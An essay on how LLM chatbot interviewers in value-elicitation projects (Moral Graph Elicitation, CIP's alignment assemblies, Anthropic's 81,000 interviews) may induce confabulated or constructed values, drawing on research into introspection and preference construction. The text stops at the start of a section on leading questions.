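# How chatbot interviewers shape the values people report

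## How chatbots interview people about their values

Value elicitation is any procedure that gets people to state what matters to them in a form others can use. Opinion polls, citizens' assemblies and psychologists' questionnaires all do this. Since 2023, some AI organisations have also used a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) to interview each participant in writing. The model asks follow-up questions based on the participant's answers and, in some projects, drafts a short statement of what the person values. The organisations hope to use these statements when deciding how AI systems should behave.

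Chatbot interviewers, like human ones, can change the values people report. Interviewer influence is the difference in what a participant ends up stating that is due to how the interviewer asked, replied or drafted. It is unusually hard to detect with values because there is no record to check the answer against, and a person who reads a well-written account of their own values may sincerely adopt it and defend it afterwards. Few experiments test this influence in value interviews. Most of the evidence comes from chatbots that interviewed people about something else, or from research with human interviewers.

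The Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit, designed Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE). In MGE, a chatbot interviews people and writes their values on cards, and participants then vote on which of two values is wiser. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs alignment assemblies, which gather public input on how AI should behave or be governed, mostly without chatbot interviews. Anthropic has used a version of its chatbot, Claude, to interview about 81,000 users.

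### Why ask the public, and why by interview

Developers train their models towards some standard of good behaviour, and somebody has to set it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid workers compare outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. In constitutional AI, a short list of written principles replaces much of the workers' feedback. With both methods, a small group of people employed or hired by a company usually chooses the standard. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* (2023), a review of its first nine months of public consultations, includes a statement by Anthropic acknowledging "the outsized role we as developers play" in selecting values. The public seems to mind. In research by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans said they trust AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use.

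*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), the paper that sets out MGE, argues that training a model simply to obey its user is not enough. It gives the example of a model that loyally serves a political campaign. Competition would push the model towards ever stronger persuasion and public debate would suffer, which most people would object to. The paper instead calls for an alignment target, a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective. This target should give fine-grained guidance, carry over to new situations, improve as more people take part, resist manipulation, look legitimate to the people it affects, and stay open to audit.

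Klingefjord and colleagues give two reasons against choosing the values for such a target by vote. Values depend on circumstances, so the most popular value in a whole population may suit few of the situations in which a model has to act. People also revise their values as they learn, so an average would hold everyone at the middle of that process. This second reason assumes that moral change is mostly progress, which a voter might dispute. Voting also requires statements to vote on, and these can be unclear. When Anthropic and CIP had Americans rate principles for a chatbot on the online platform Polis, the resulting shared values included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". The first reads like a product wish and the second like a policy, and nobody can tell whether two people who vote for the same statement have the same thing in mind.

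According to *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024), structured surveys reach many people but leave little room for thoughts the survey's writers did not anticipate, while conversational interviews go deeper but take a lot of human time. An AI interviewer could offer depth and also reach many people. Some evidence for this comes from AI-led interviews about meaning in life, a subject close to values. LSE (2025) reports that respondents in these interviews wrote 142% more words than respondents typing into open-text fields, and that a team of sociology PhD students judged the interviews comparable to those of an average human expert.

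Longer answers are not necessarily more accurate, and an interview may change the views it is meant to measure. The Ohio State Democracy Institute's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes a study of political opinions (not values) in which participants justified their initial answers to an AI interviewer. When the researchers asked again later, views had become more polarised, by 0.064 points on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs. These shifts are very small, but participants only had to explain their answers, and MGE requires much more of people.

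### Moral Graph Elicitation, step by step

MGE needs an interview because of how it defines a value. Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend wants it to be open and to allow for intimacy. Opening hours are only a means to dinner, but the person cherishes the intimacy, so it counts as a value. The paper then narrows the definition using attentional policies, which are criteria a person pays attention to when making a choice. An attentional policy is constitutive if the person regards attending to it as part of living well. A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that often go together in one kind of choice.

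This scheme describes values more precisely. It splits "honesty" into several values, because one person attends to doubts about the evidence for a claim, another to the ways a listener could misread it, and a third to whether the words match an inner sense of truth. But hardly anyone describes their values this way unprompted. People usually offer goals, norms, rules or slogans, and the chatbot has to guide them from these to a list of things they attend to.

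The interview opens with a contentious question that a user might ask ChatGPT. Participants in the 2023 trial chose one of three. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The chatbot then asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. Participants write only their first answer before the model responds to them, and that answer may be as short as "Abortion is murder".

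From there the chatbot has four questioning strategies. It usually starts by asking what the participant pays attention to when making similar choices guided by the value they have begun to express. If they answer with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot can ask what "good thing" the rule is there to enable. If they cannot answer, it can ask about a time when they lived by this value or a similar one, and what they paid attention to then. If no story comes to mind, it can ask about role models they admire for embodying the value, and what those people would pay attention to. Participants have to reconstruct more as the interview moves down this sequence, and with a role model they have to infer what someone else pays attention to.

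Once the chatbot has a set of attentional policies, it is instructed to check that they are constitutive for the participant, not merely instrumental. The chatbot therefore determines which of a person's reasons count as values. The paper reports this instruction but not how often the chatbot followed it or how many policies it filtered out.

A second prompt then turns the surviving policies into a values card, with a title, a short summary and a list of things the participant supposedly pays attention to. Before showing the card, the system compares it with cards from earlier interviews. If it finds a match, it shows the older card instead, so participants may see wording that came from someone else's interview. They can ask for changes until they are satisfied with the card. In the one transcript the paper prints in full, editing the card means talking further with the chatbot.

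Participants then voted. In one step, they saw a selection of other people's cards and picked those they thought wise to apply in their scenario. They picked cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the other two scenarios 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues read this as evidence that the values generalise, but the way the cards were written could equally explain it. One model wrote them all in one format, and a card about informed autonomy or personal growth sounds good in most settings. In another step, each participant read three stories written by GPT-4 about fictional people who move from one value to another, and answered yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person had become wiser. Where a majority agrees, the system records that one value is wiser than the other in that context.

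The result is a moral graph, which the paper defines as G = (S, C, U, V, E). S stands for the scenarios, C for moral contexts (short phrases such as "When advising someone in distress", which a language model generates from the scenarios), U for the users, V for the values on their cards and E for the directed edges between values, which record judgements that one value is wiser than another. The process is a function that takes S and U and returns C, V and E. The researchers find the leading value for a context with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links. If one participant holds that A is wiser than B, and another that D is wiser than A, the first vote also counts indirectly for D. The function has no term for the interviewer, although a language model helped produce all three outputs.

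With support from OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, the institute recruited 500 people to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. It found them through Prolific, a service that supplies research participants. GPT-4 conducted the interviews. The median participant took 15 minutes to finish everything, including the votes, and 97% of participants arrived at a values card. After duplicates were merged, the graph had 85 values and 100 edges.

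Klingefjord and colleagues argue that such cards should be hard to fake. They say that only someone who regularly acts on a value comes to know the path of attention that goes with it, so a rousing speech or social pressure cannot easily produce a detailed card. This is a sensible defence against slogans, but it gives no protection when the chatbot supplies the details and the participant agrees. They acknowledge model bias as a limitation only for the stories, and call for more work on how far a convincing story can sway people. They don't raise the same concern about the questions or the cards. The trial could not have measured bias from those sources, because it only compared how participants felt about the process with how people felt about two Polis consultations of 300 people each. It did not test what similar people would have said to a different interviewer.

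The gap also affects the claim to auditability. Anyone can trace a winning value back through the graph to an individual's input, but only by way of a text that GPT-4 wrote after steering the conversation with that person.

The Meaning Alignment Institute has since moved towards larger questions. The 2024 paper left training models on a moral graph to future work and mentioned that a new, larger graph was in preparation. One of the institute's project pages lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph", and the fine-tuning of an open-source model on it, as funded and in progress. The word "synthetic" suggests that models would supply much of what participants supplied in 2023. The institute's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, still presents MGE as a research highlight. In 2025 the institute's newsletter turned to market mechanisms for an economy after human-level AI, and to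 a programme for aligning AI systems together with the institutions that use them. The institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* sketches an AI assistant that acts as a steward of its user's values, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) develops the programme under the heading of "thick models of value". Such an assistant would also have to find out what its user values, so it would raise the same problem as a chatbot interviewer.

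### Alignment assemblies and Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) began its assemblies in February 2023. The overview page of its *Alignment Assemblies* lists five pilots, each with a partner and a core question. Global Dialogues, a larger international series, launched in February 2025.

| Partner or series | Question for participants | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Summit for Democracy | How generative AI affects democracy | – |
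| OpenAI | Which risks of language models to measure and mitigate | A wikisurvey, the type of tool to which All Our Ideas belongs |
| Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | How policy should respond to generative AI | The vTaiwan consultation process |
| Anthropic | Which principles AI should follow | Polis |
| Creative Commons | How to respond to the use of its licensed works in AI training | – |
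| Global Dialogues | Recurring questions about AI, plus questions from partners | Remesh, with participants from Prolific |

(A dash means that CIP's overview doesn't name a tool for that pilot.) On Polis, people submit short statements and vote on one another's, and the software highlights those with broad support across different groups. All Our Ideas shows participants two ideas at a time, and they pick one or add a new one. On Remesh, many people type answers to an open question at the same time, then rate other people's answers.

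The Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) accounts of the 2023 pilots describe no language model that questioned participants, restated their views to them or drafted statements for them, but they do describe intervention by organisers. In the OpenAI process, organisers started the conversation with seed statements, which outnumbered the statements the public contributed. CIP reports that the five most popular statements at the end all came from participants. This is decent evidence that the seed statements did not determine which statements became most popular, but they may still have set the subjects and phrasing that participants took up.

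The organisers also rephrased or deleted statements that were nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or that they could not act on. Their example of the last kind is a participant's view that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. Removing nonsense doesn't change anyone's values, but this last rule applies to a clear value only because it rejects the exercise.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports six Global Dialogues that year, with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries, and lists "AI-enabled facilitated deliberation and translation" among the methods. That phrase could mean that a model words the questions or that it only groups the answers, and these uses would influence people to very different degrees. The project's *Global Dialogues* invites partners to submit questions about what people think of their "current pet hypotheses", and offers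 help with the design. Sessions last 15 to 60 minutes.

The assemblies are open to influence from question wording, seed statements, other people's statements, editing, translation, and the organisers' published summaries. Cues about what the organisers would like to hear can also affect participants, as they can elsewhere. Judging by CIP's descriptions, the 2023 pilots are not open to the kinds of influence that need a conversation partner: a follow-up question that builds on one person's last answer, a flattering restatement of that answer, or a personal card that awaits approval. Someone whose statement appears unedited on Polis has at least chosen the words. Reaching the same conclusion about Global Dialogues would require a fuller description of what the facilitating model does.

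### Anthropic's 81,000 interviews

By far the largest of these projects asks people about their hopes and fears for AI, including the values involved. It uses Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude with instructions for conducting interviews. According to Anthropic, the process has three stages. First, researchers define a study's questions and goals, and Claude drafts an interview guide that they refine. Claude then interviews each participant, adjusting its follow-up questions to the answers. Finally, Claude looks for themes and picks illustrative quotations, while researchers check and interpret the findings.

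In a first test in 2025, a chatbot interviewed 1,250 professionals about their use of AI at work. The research team put its hypotheses about each group into the system prompt, the model's standing instructions (Anthropic, 2025). Human interviewers usually know the hypotheses too, which methods textbooks rightly warn about. The interview answers also differed from observed behaviour. In the interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role in their work as augmenting what they do and 35% as automating it, while Anthropic's analysis of actual conversations with Claude had found 47% augmentation and 49% automation. The company offers several explanations, including that the two samples differed and that people may see their own use as more collaborative than it is.

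A larger study followed in December 2025, when Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part over one week. The 80,508 participants came from 159 countries and used 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, calls it the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever, as far as the company knows. Everyone got the same list of questions, with follow-ups that varied. The main question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Others asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and whether its development could go against the vision or the person's values. Claude-based classifiers then put each participant's main wish into a single category. Professional excellence was the most common at 18.8%, while 11.1% wanted time freedom and 9.7% financial independence.

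One follow-up question deserves attention, because it resembles MGE's question about the underlying good. Many participants began by talking about productivity. The interviewer then asked about the hope behind it, what fulfilling this vision would enable for them, and other priorities came up. A wish to automate email became a wish for more time with family. Anthropic treats the second answer as what these people wanted all along. That may be right, since people do often name a means first. Yet the question presupposes that there is a further hope behind the wish for productivity, and time with family is an answer that almost anyone can give sincerely. Had a random half of the participants not received the probe, Anthropic could at least have said how many people it moved from one category to another. (Even this would not settle which of the two answers was the truer one.)

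Anthropic considers whether the form of its interview shaped the results. The interviewer asked for positive visions first and then for concerns about them, which may have led people to dwell on tensions between the two. The company argues that an effect of the format should be about equal across themes, whereas hopes and fears on the same theme occurred together between 1.6 and 3.0 times as often as chance would predict, depending on the theme. This is a reasonable argument that question order is not the whole explanation, but it does not rule out an effect of the adaptive follow-up questions, which varied with the theme and the person and could produce an uneven pattern.

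Outside researchers have raised broader objections. In *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) argue that a model can collect qualitative data without doing qualitative research. They say a human interviewer notices tone and demeanour as well as words, and responds in the moment. Human researchers also have positionality, meaning a standpoint shaped by their identity, history and relation to the people they study, which affects what participants will tell them. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may discuss debt more freely with a person of similar background. Human researchers also practise reflexivity, which means continually examining how their own assumptions shape the work and telling readers about it. Cotter, De and Kumar argue that a model has neither positionality nor reflexivity. Cotter also said in the Penn State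 College of IST's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on The Conversation* (2026) that Anthropic's framing seemed to misunderstand or misconstrue what qualitative research offers.

Cotter and colleagues base their argument on what models are and do not compare transcripts. Parts of the argument seem too strong. They describe the interviewer as executing fixed instructions, but its questions change with the answers, and raters in the LSE study found AI-led interviews about as good as an average expert's. They also argue that lacking a personal standpoint does not make a model neutral, because its training data and its developers' choices carry dominant worldviews into the conversation. They add that Anthropic did not specify which prompts or hypotheses guided the follow-up questions in the large study.

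Scale makes this worse because one model with one set of instructions can bring the same habits to all 80,508 interviews. In a team of human interviewers, each person's habits affect only their own interviews, and different people's habits partly cancel out. However, researchers can rerun a model with different instructions, which they cannot do with a person, and they can publish everything it was told and wrote. The Meaning Alignment Institute has published its interview prompts in an open repository, and Anthropic released the transcripts of its first 1,250 interviews.

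### Where a model's words can enter an answer

In the projects above, a language model can influence the result at the following points between the opening question and publication, though no single project includes all of them.

1. The interview plan. Claude drafts the guide for Anthropic's studies, and researchers revise it. In MGE the institute supplied the opening scenarios.
2. Follow-up questions, which can take for granted something the participant has not said, such as a deeper hope behind a practical wish.
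3. Restatements. A chatbot that sums up the last answer before it asks the next question gives the participant a new version to respond to.
4. The check on what counts as a value. In MGE the chatbot sorts constitutive criteria from instrumental ones, and only the former go on the card.
5. The draft. A model chooses the title, the summary and the list on a values card, and the participant reacts to finished wording.
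6. A card from somebody else's interview, which MGE shows when its matching step finds one that seems to express the same value.
7. Replies to objections. When a participant disputes a card, the chatbot can change the text, or it can explain why the text should stand.
8. Stories and context labels for the votes, which tell participants in what sense one value might improve on another.
9. Translation, in Global Dialogues and in Anthropic's interviews across 70 languages.
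10. Classification, summaries and the choice of quotations after the interview. These can change the public record of what people value, but hardly the participants' own beliefs, since the conversation is already over.

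## Confabulating a value, constructing one and discovering one

A model's words sometimes shape an answer harmlessly, by helping a person say what she has cared about for years. At other times they give her a new value that she mistakes for an old one, which is confabulation. A confabulation is a sincere account of one's own reasons or values that, unknown to the speaker, is ungrounded. Neurologists first used the word for patients with memory disorders who fill the gaps with events that never happened, but healthy people do something similar when they explain their choices. In induced confabulation, the interviewer supplies or steers the content.

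### Four conditions

Imagine a woman who answers MGE's question about the ten-year-old who won't do his homework. She first writes that the boy should lose his computer until the homework is done. Some turns later she accepts a card about sparking a child's curiosity, and tells the chatbot that this is what she has always cared about. This is induced confabulation if four things are true:

1. She sincerely presents the value as one that already guided her.
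2. It did not guide her.
3. The interviewer's words supplied its content.
4. She does not know that the value came from the interviewer.

Everyone in MGE knows that the chatbot typed the card, but knowing this is not enough to make the fourth condition fail. A participant would also have to know that the value itself came from the chatbot. People can watch a ghost-writer at work and still believe, rightly or wrongly, that he is only writing down what they think.

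If the woman had lived by the value but never found words for it, the second condition fails, and the chatbot has helped her even if it wrote every word on the card. Satterfield's *In Search of Value Literacy* (2001) argues that the direct, emotionally neutral questions of standard surveys are poorly suited to some environmental values, especially ethical ones, and turns to stories and other indirect methods. An interviewer who doesn't help people find words also biases the results, because values that are hard to express will go unreported.

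A constructed value is one that a person forms while answering. Suppose she says, "I'd never thought about it, but now that you ask, I'd want him to be curious." The first condition fails, because she claims nothing about her past. (If she works the value out unaided and then backdates it, she has confabulated, but the interviewer did not induce it.)

She might also tell the chatbot that it has talked her out of her old view. This is knowing persuasion, and the fourth condition fails because she can name the source. She can check whether the chatbot's arguments were any good, which someone who mistakes the new value for one she already held has no reason to do.

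Polite agreement looks much the same on the screen. She accepts the card because it sounds pleasant or because she wants to finish and get paid, but privately she still thinks homework comes first. She isn't sincere, so the first condition fails, and she knows whose value it is, so the fourth fails too. Her answer misleads the researchers but doesn't change her values.

### What people know about their own choices

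Induced confabulation can happen only if people can be wrong about what has guided them without noticing. The classic evidence that they can comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which reviews experiments run by human researchers, none of which was a value interview.

In the best-known experiment, which posed as a consumer survey, the researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misunderstood the question or were dealing with a madman. (Nisbett and Wilson came across the effect by accident, while trying without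 success to manipulate the smell of the garments.)

They explain such answers by saying that people who give a reason judge what would plausibly lead someone to such a choice, rather than recalling how they decided. This judgement feels like introspection. Knit and sheerness are plausible reasons to prefer a stocking, unlike its place on a table.

Nisbett tested this idea with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on a job applicant in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant and then said how far each fact had swayed them. Other people, who saw no file, guessed how such facts would sway a judgement. Both groups were right about how the facts affected judgements of the applicant's intelligence, with correlations to the true effects of 0.94 for the readers and 0.98 for the guessers. Nisbett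 and Wilson attributed this to culture, which specifies fairly clearly what counts as a sign of intelligence. But the readers' reports correlated with the true effects at only −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 for judgements of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed. The guessers did neither better nor worse, so having made the judgements themselves gave the readers no advantage.

This matters for chatbot interviews because a model trained on a huge amount of human writing should be very good at making plausible guesses about what guides people. If it offers a participant such a guess about herself, she may check only whether it is plausible. This is an inference from the theory, since these experiments did not involve chatbots.

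Even a true memory can be the wrong explanation for what someone did. In an experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, some participants took a dummy pill after hearing that it would cause palpitations and trembling. They then accepted electric shocks with four times the amperage that other participants would take, apparently because they blamed their symptoms on the pill. When the experimenter asked why they had taken so much, a typical answer was that they used to build radios at 13 or 14 and had maybe got used to shocks. Presumably they had built radios. The same may apply to the personal stories that MGE's chatbot asks for.

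Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. In some studies, the factor the researchers varied may have contributed to people's responses without being the main cause, in which case people were right to name something else. The studies also can't rule out that people could be accurate under other conditions, such as after coaching or when interrupted in the middle of a decision. Later critics objected that the review never defines the mental processes that people supposedly can't access, and that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-applicant experiment and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking. They wanted researchers to study when people have such access rather than whether they do.

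Philosophers still disagree about how to interpret the stockings case. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) contends that sceptical interpretations fail to identify the appropriate targets of introspection. One objection of this kind might be that a shopper who says one pair feels sheerer may be correctly reporting her impression but wrong about its cause, since nothing in her experience could have told her that the pair's position produced it.

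Nisbett and Wilson similarly concede that people know what they are attending to at any given moment, and know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. This helps MGE, which asks what people pay attention to, not what caused their choices. But the concession is about attention at the time, and the interview asks about it afterwards, sometimes years later. Nisbett and Wilson expect accounts to become more stereotyped with delay, as people forget what was there and fill in what would make sense.

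The experiment in their review closest to induced confabulation is by Goethals and Reckman (1973). High-school students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing, the policy of transporting pupils to other schools to achieve racial integration. One or two weeks later, students met in groups of three who shared the same view on busing to discuss it. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued persistently for the opposite view. Most of those who had favoured busing ended up against it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original opinion, and reminded them that the answers could be checked against the first questionnaire. A control group remembered accurately. On average, the students who had started out in favour remembered having been against busing. No student reported a change of mind, and most said that the discussion had broadened their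 awareness of the issues or supported what they already thought.

All four conditions seem to hold here, with the planted student in the interviewer's place. Still, busing is a policy rather than a value, and the planted student was trying hard to win, which a chatbot interviewer isn't instructed to do. The experiment shows that people can lose track of a change of mind very soon after it happens, but not how often an interviewer's gentle questions would cause one.

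### Values that take shape during the answer

People may also fail to report what guided them because there was nothing definite to report. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff raised this possibility in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), where he contrasted two views of what a researcher can find. On one view, people already hold a value for any question, so the researcher only has to ask clearly and avoid influencing the answer. On the other, people hold a few basic values and have to work out what these imply for the question asked. Fischhoff also described a middle position, on which people have stable but partial views of an issue and need help to see the rest of it.

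Researchers who assume that people have ready-made values may read too much into an answer that somebody made up a moment ago. If they assume instead that people have only basic values, they will want to help people work out their answers, and may end up supplying those answers themselves.

Fischhoff expects people to have ready-made values mostly where an issue is familiar, has consequences for them, and comes up in public discussion. Abortion meets these conditions for many Americans, but the question of what ChatGPT should consider when a stranger asks it about abortion does not, and hardly anyone can have had a settled view on that in 2023. In a later handbook chapter on environmental goods, Fischhoff (2005) says people derive a value for a specific question from their more general values. MGE's participants probably had to do the same.

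*Measuring Labile Values* ("labile" means easily changed), a review of pre-chatbot research, warns that when people have no well-formed values, the way they are questioned may be a major factor in shaping them. Questioning can introduce random errors, systematic errors or unduly extreme judgements. But the review also says there may be no substitute for an interactive procedure, so the risk of influence does not automatically make a questionnaire better than a conversation.

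The best experimental evidence for construction concerns preferences. Slovic begins *The Construction of Preference* (1995) with a story about three baseball umpires, taken from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the research on preferences fits the third umpire best.

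One experiment took place on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Participants considered two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average:

(11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9

(2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9

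When participants had to choose between the safer bet and the riskier one, they split about evenly. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the riskier one higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. The same people therefore preferred one bet or the other depending on how the researchers asked.

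Slovic explains this largely by attention. A price is a sum of money, so people who set one give more weight to the sums they could win, while people who choose give more weight to the odds. In a study that logged what people looked at on a computer screen, those who reversed their preferences spent more of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing.

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the effect. They addressed thirteen possible objections and still found it. Other researchers later eliminated it in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Value interviews have no such penalties, and it is hard to imagine what those penalties would be.

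Another experiment comes closer to values. Participants tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer, but when they priced each, they tended to put a higher price on the computer. This reversal occurred in 41% of participants. Slovic suggests that choosing makes people look for reasons, and that there are nobler reasons for wanting clean air than for wanting a better computer. A chatbot that keeps asking for the good behind a rule also makes people look for reasons, so by analogy it may favour values that sound noble over values that decide what people do.

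Slovic limits his claim about construction to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, so it doesn't imply that every value is a product of the interview. He also doesn't treat construction as a defect. In an article on valuing the environment, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) wrote that survey designers should work "not as archaeologists" but as architects, helping people to build a value they can defend. The philosopher Douglas MacLean applied the same idea to medicine. He argued that if a patient's preferences form while the doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to construct them, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient.

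However, a value that someone constructs during the interview should be recorded as dating from the interview. MGE's cards have no date, and a participant could accept one simply as a good description of what she cares about now. But the argument that cards are hard to fake applies only to values that people have already acted on, and she has not yet acted on a value she has just constructed.

### What Taylor's view of articulation can justify

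Klingefjord and colleagues take MGE's definition of a value from Charles Taylor's *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), which describes people as evaluating their options in terms such as noble and base, or deep and shallow. The essay also describes what happens when people put such evaluations into words, and that account can be used to defend MGE's interviews on philosophical grounds.

1. Much of what matters to a person starts as an inarticulate sense. She is ashamed of something she did and admires a neighbour for something else, and couldn't say why.
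2. Putting this sense into words also changes it. If she comes to describe her strictness as fear that her son will fail as she did, her attitude to his homework is no longer quite the same.
3. Nobody invents the words alone. They come from parents, churches, novels and friends.
4. So other people's words have helped to shape every value that anyone has put into words, including those that are most clearly a person's own.
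5. Therefore, if an interviewer's words have shaped a value, that alone is no fault.

The first two premises follow Taylor's essay. The third is a theme of his *Sources of the Self* (1989), where he argues that people become selves only in conversation with others. Klingefjord and colleagues do not make this argument, but they report that participants found the process clarifying and left with a better idea of what was important to them, as one would expect if the argument applied.

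The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that each person already holds a finished value, which a careful enough interviewer could record without changing it. But it shows only that influence is not a fault in itself, and Taylor himself rejects the further inference that a particular influence was fine. On his account, an articulation is meant to be faithful to the sense it expresses, and it can fail. Otherwise people could never deceive themselves about what they value.

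Although describing a value changes it, the description can still be faithful. One way to judge this is to look at evidence of the person's earlier sense of what mattered, such as what she noticed, what she regretted and what she gave something up for. A faithful card fits this evidence, including the awkward parts. If the woman once let the homework slide so that her son could finish sorting his beetles, and was secretly pleased, the curiosity card may well express something that was already there. If she mostly remembers being irritated whenever he drifted from his sums to his beetles, the card describes a parent she would like to have been.

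On this reading, whether the value guided her is a matter of degree. A defender of MGE can appeal to Taylor in borderline cases, where a card sharpens a vague concern so much that nobody can say whether the value is old or new. That defense fails in clear cases, where the card matches nothing in her past beyond what would fit almost any parent.

The participant's feeling of clarity can't replace this test, because a successful suggestion might feel clarifying, just as a good articulation should. Goethals and Reckman's students said the discussion had broadened their awareness, but they had forgotten which side they started on.

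### Saying it first and living by it later

Derek Strijbos and Leon de Bruin offer a bolder defence in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (2015). They argue that when people say what they want or believe, they also shape themselves, because they then adjust their behaviour to fit what they said. Philosophers usually treat confabulation as a failed report about one's own mind, but a shopper who wrongly says she chose the stockings for their sheerness may look for sheer ones next time, making her explanation true of later choices.

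The strict mother could accept the values card about curiosity, go home, and start asking her son about his beetles. A year later, it would be unfair to tell her that curiosity isn't one of her values.

However, if she said she had always cared about curiosity, that claim remains false whatever she does later. She also has to follow through. When people declare a value to their families, somebody will remember and hold them to it, but a paid participant in a 15-minute online interview may never think of the card again. The project records the value on the day of the interview, whether or not she follows through.

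On Strijbos and de Bruin's view, people may come to live by cards whose content the chatbot supplied. The chatbot would then have changed the participants as well as the data, and an organisation that wanted to learn the public's values would have helped to create them.

### One card, three participants

One card from the 2023 trial is titled "Igniting Curiosity". Its list includes moments when the user's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. Suppose three parents see this card at the end of their interviews and all say it represents what they care about.

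Maya has raised her children this way for years. She has stopped on walks to look at ants and let dinner go cold over an experiment with vinegar. She had never thought of this as a value, and the chatbot gave her words for it. Tom arrived believing in discipline. The chatbot asked whether there were moments when his son's eyes lit up. There were, and the question moved him. He now says this is what fatherhood has always been about for him. Joan thinks the card sounds nice and wants to finish.

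In the moral graph, these are three endorsements of one value. Whether the difference between them matters depends on the claim they are used to support. Only Maya's endorsement supports the claim that the value comes from experience. Tom's also supports the claim that people accept the value once they have considered it, as long as his view isn't presented as long-held. Joan's supports neither claim.

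The simplest step is to ask all three whether they saw things this way before today. If Tom says that the idea is new to him, he has constructed a value or knowingly accepted one, and it can be truthfully recorded that way. If he insists that he has always thought so, the question has not helped, because a person who confabulates would sincerely say the same thing.

The transcript shows that Tom's first answers were about discipline and that the chatbot asked about curiosity before he mentioned it. This is good evidence of where the idea came from, but weaker evidence of whether he already held the value. Maya may have opened with a slogan too, and she needed the chatbot's words as much as he did.

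Researchers could ask for episodes that the card does not mention, especially ones in which acting on the value meant giving something up. Maya can cite the cold dinner. Tom can probably find a memory too, as the radio-builders did, so the researchers need a way to judge how much his story shows. They could adapt a standard from Nisbett and Wilson, under which a report counts as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than what an observer could produce from a general description. Researchers could give the card to strangers, ask them to invent episodes from the life of someone who holds this value, and see whether judges can tell the inventions from the participants' stories. If they can't, the stories are not evidence that the value is old. A true but ordinary story would also fail this test, so a failure would not prove that Tom had confabulated.

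Raising objections might help an interviewer identify Joan. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, studied values that people say they would never trade for anything else, such as the protection of old-growth forest. Asking people to think of counterexamples had some effect on these values. An interviewer could similarly ask when something else should matter more than curiosity. Maya has probably met such cases, such as a curious child finding matches, and can say where her limits are. Joan may drop the value at once because she never held it. But a good counterexample can also lead people to drop values they have long held, and a recent convert may defend a new value more fiercely than someone who has lived with its drawbacks. Swapping Joan's card for a different one would be a stricter test, but choice blindness experiments, in which people overlook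 such swaps, suggest that sincere participants could fail it too.

Tests of stability, which repeat the question after some weeks, should produce a different answer from Joan if she no longer remembers what she agreed to. They are less reliable for Tom. If he has gone home and acted on the card, he will give the same answer as Maya, with recent examples to support it, and by then he will actually value curiosity. Only evidence from before the interview can show that he did not value it earlier. Researchers could have all three parents write about homework before the first chatbot message, but Maya would do badly on that test because she had no words for her value until the chatbot offered some. An old email to a teacher, or what one of her children remembers, would be better evidence of it.

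## Leading questions

A leading question presupposes, suggests or favours an answer the participant has not given. The chatbot asked Tom one when it asked whether his son's eyes ever lit up. Social scientists have studied such questions from human interviewers for about a century, and since 2024 a few have tested them in chatbots. The chatbot experiments below all concern memory for facts, so applying their results to values takes some care.

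### Five ways to lead

Suppose a mother has told the chatbot only that her son should lose his computer until his homework is done. The table shows five ways the chatbot could lead her, each next to a more open question. For the last one, suppose she has also mentioned in passing that the boy likes beetles.

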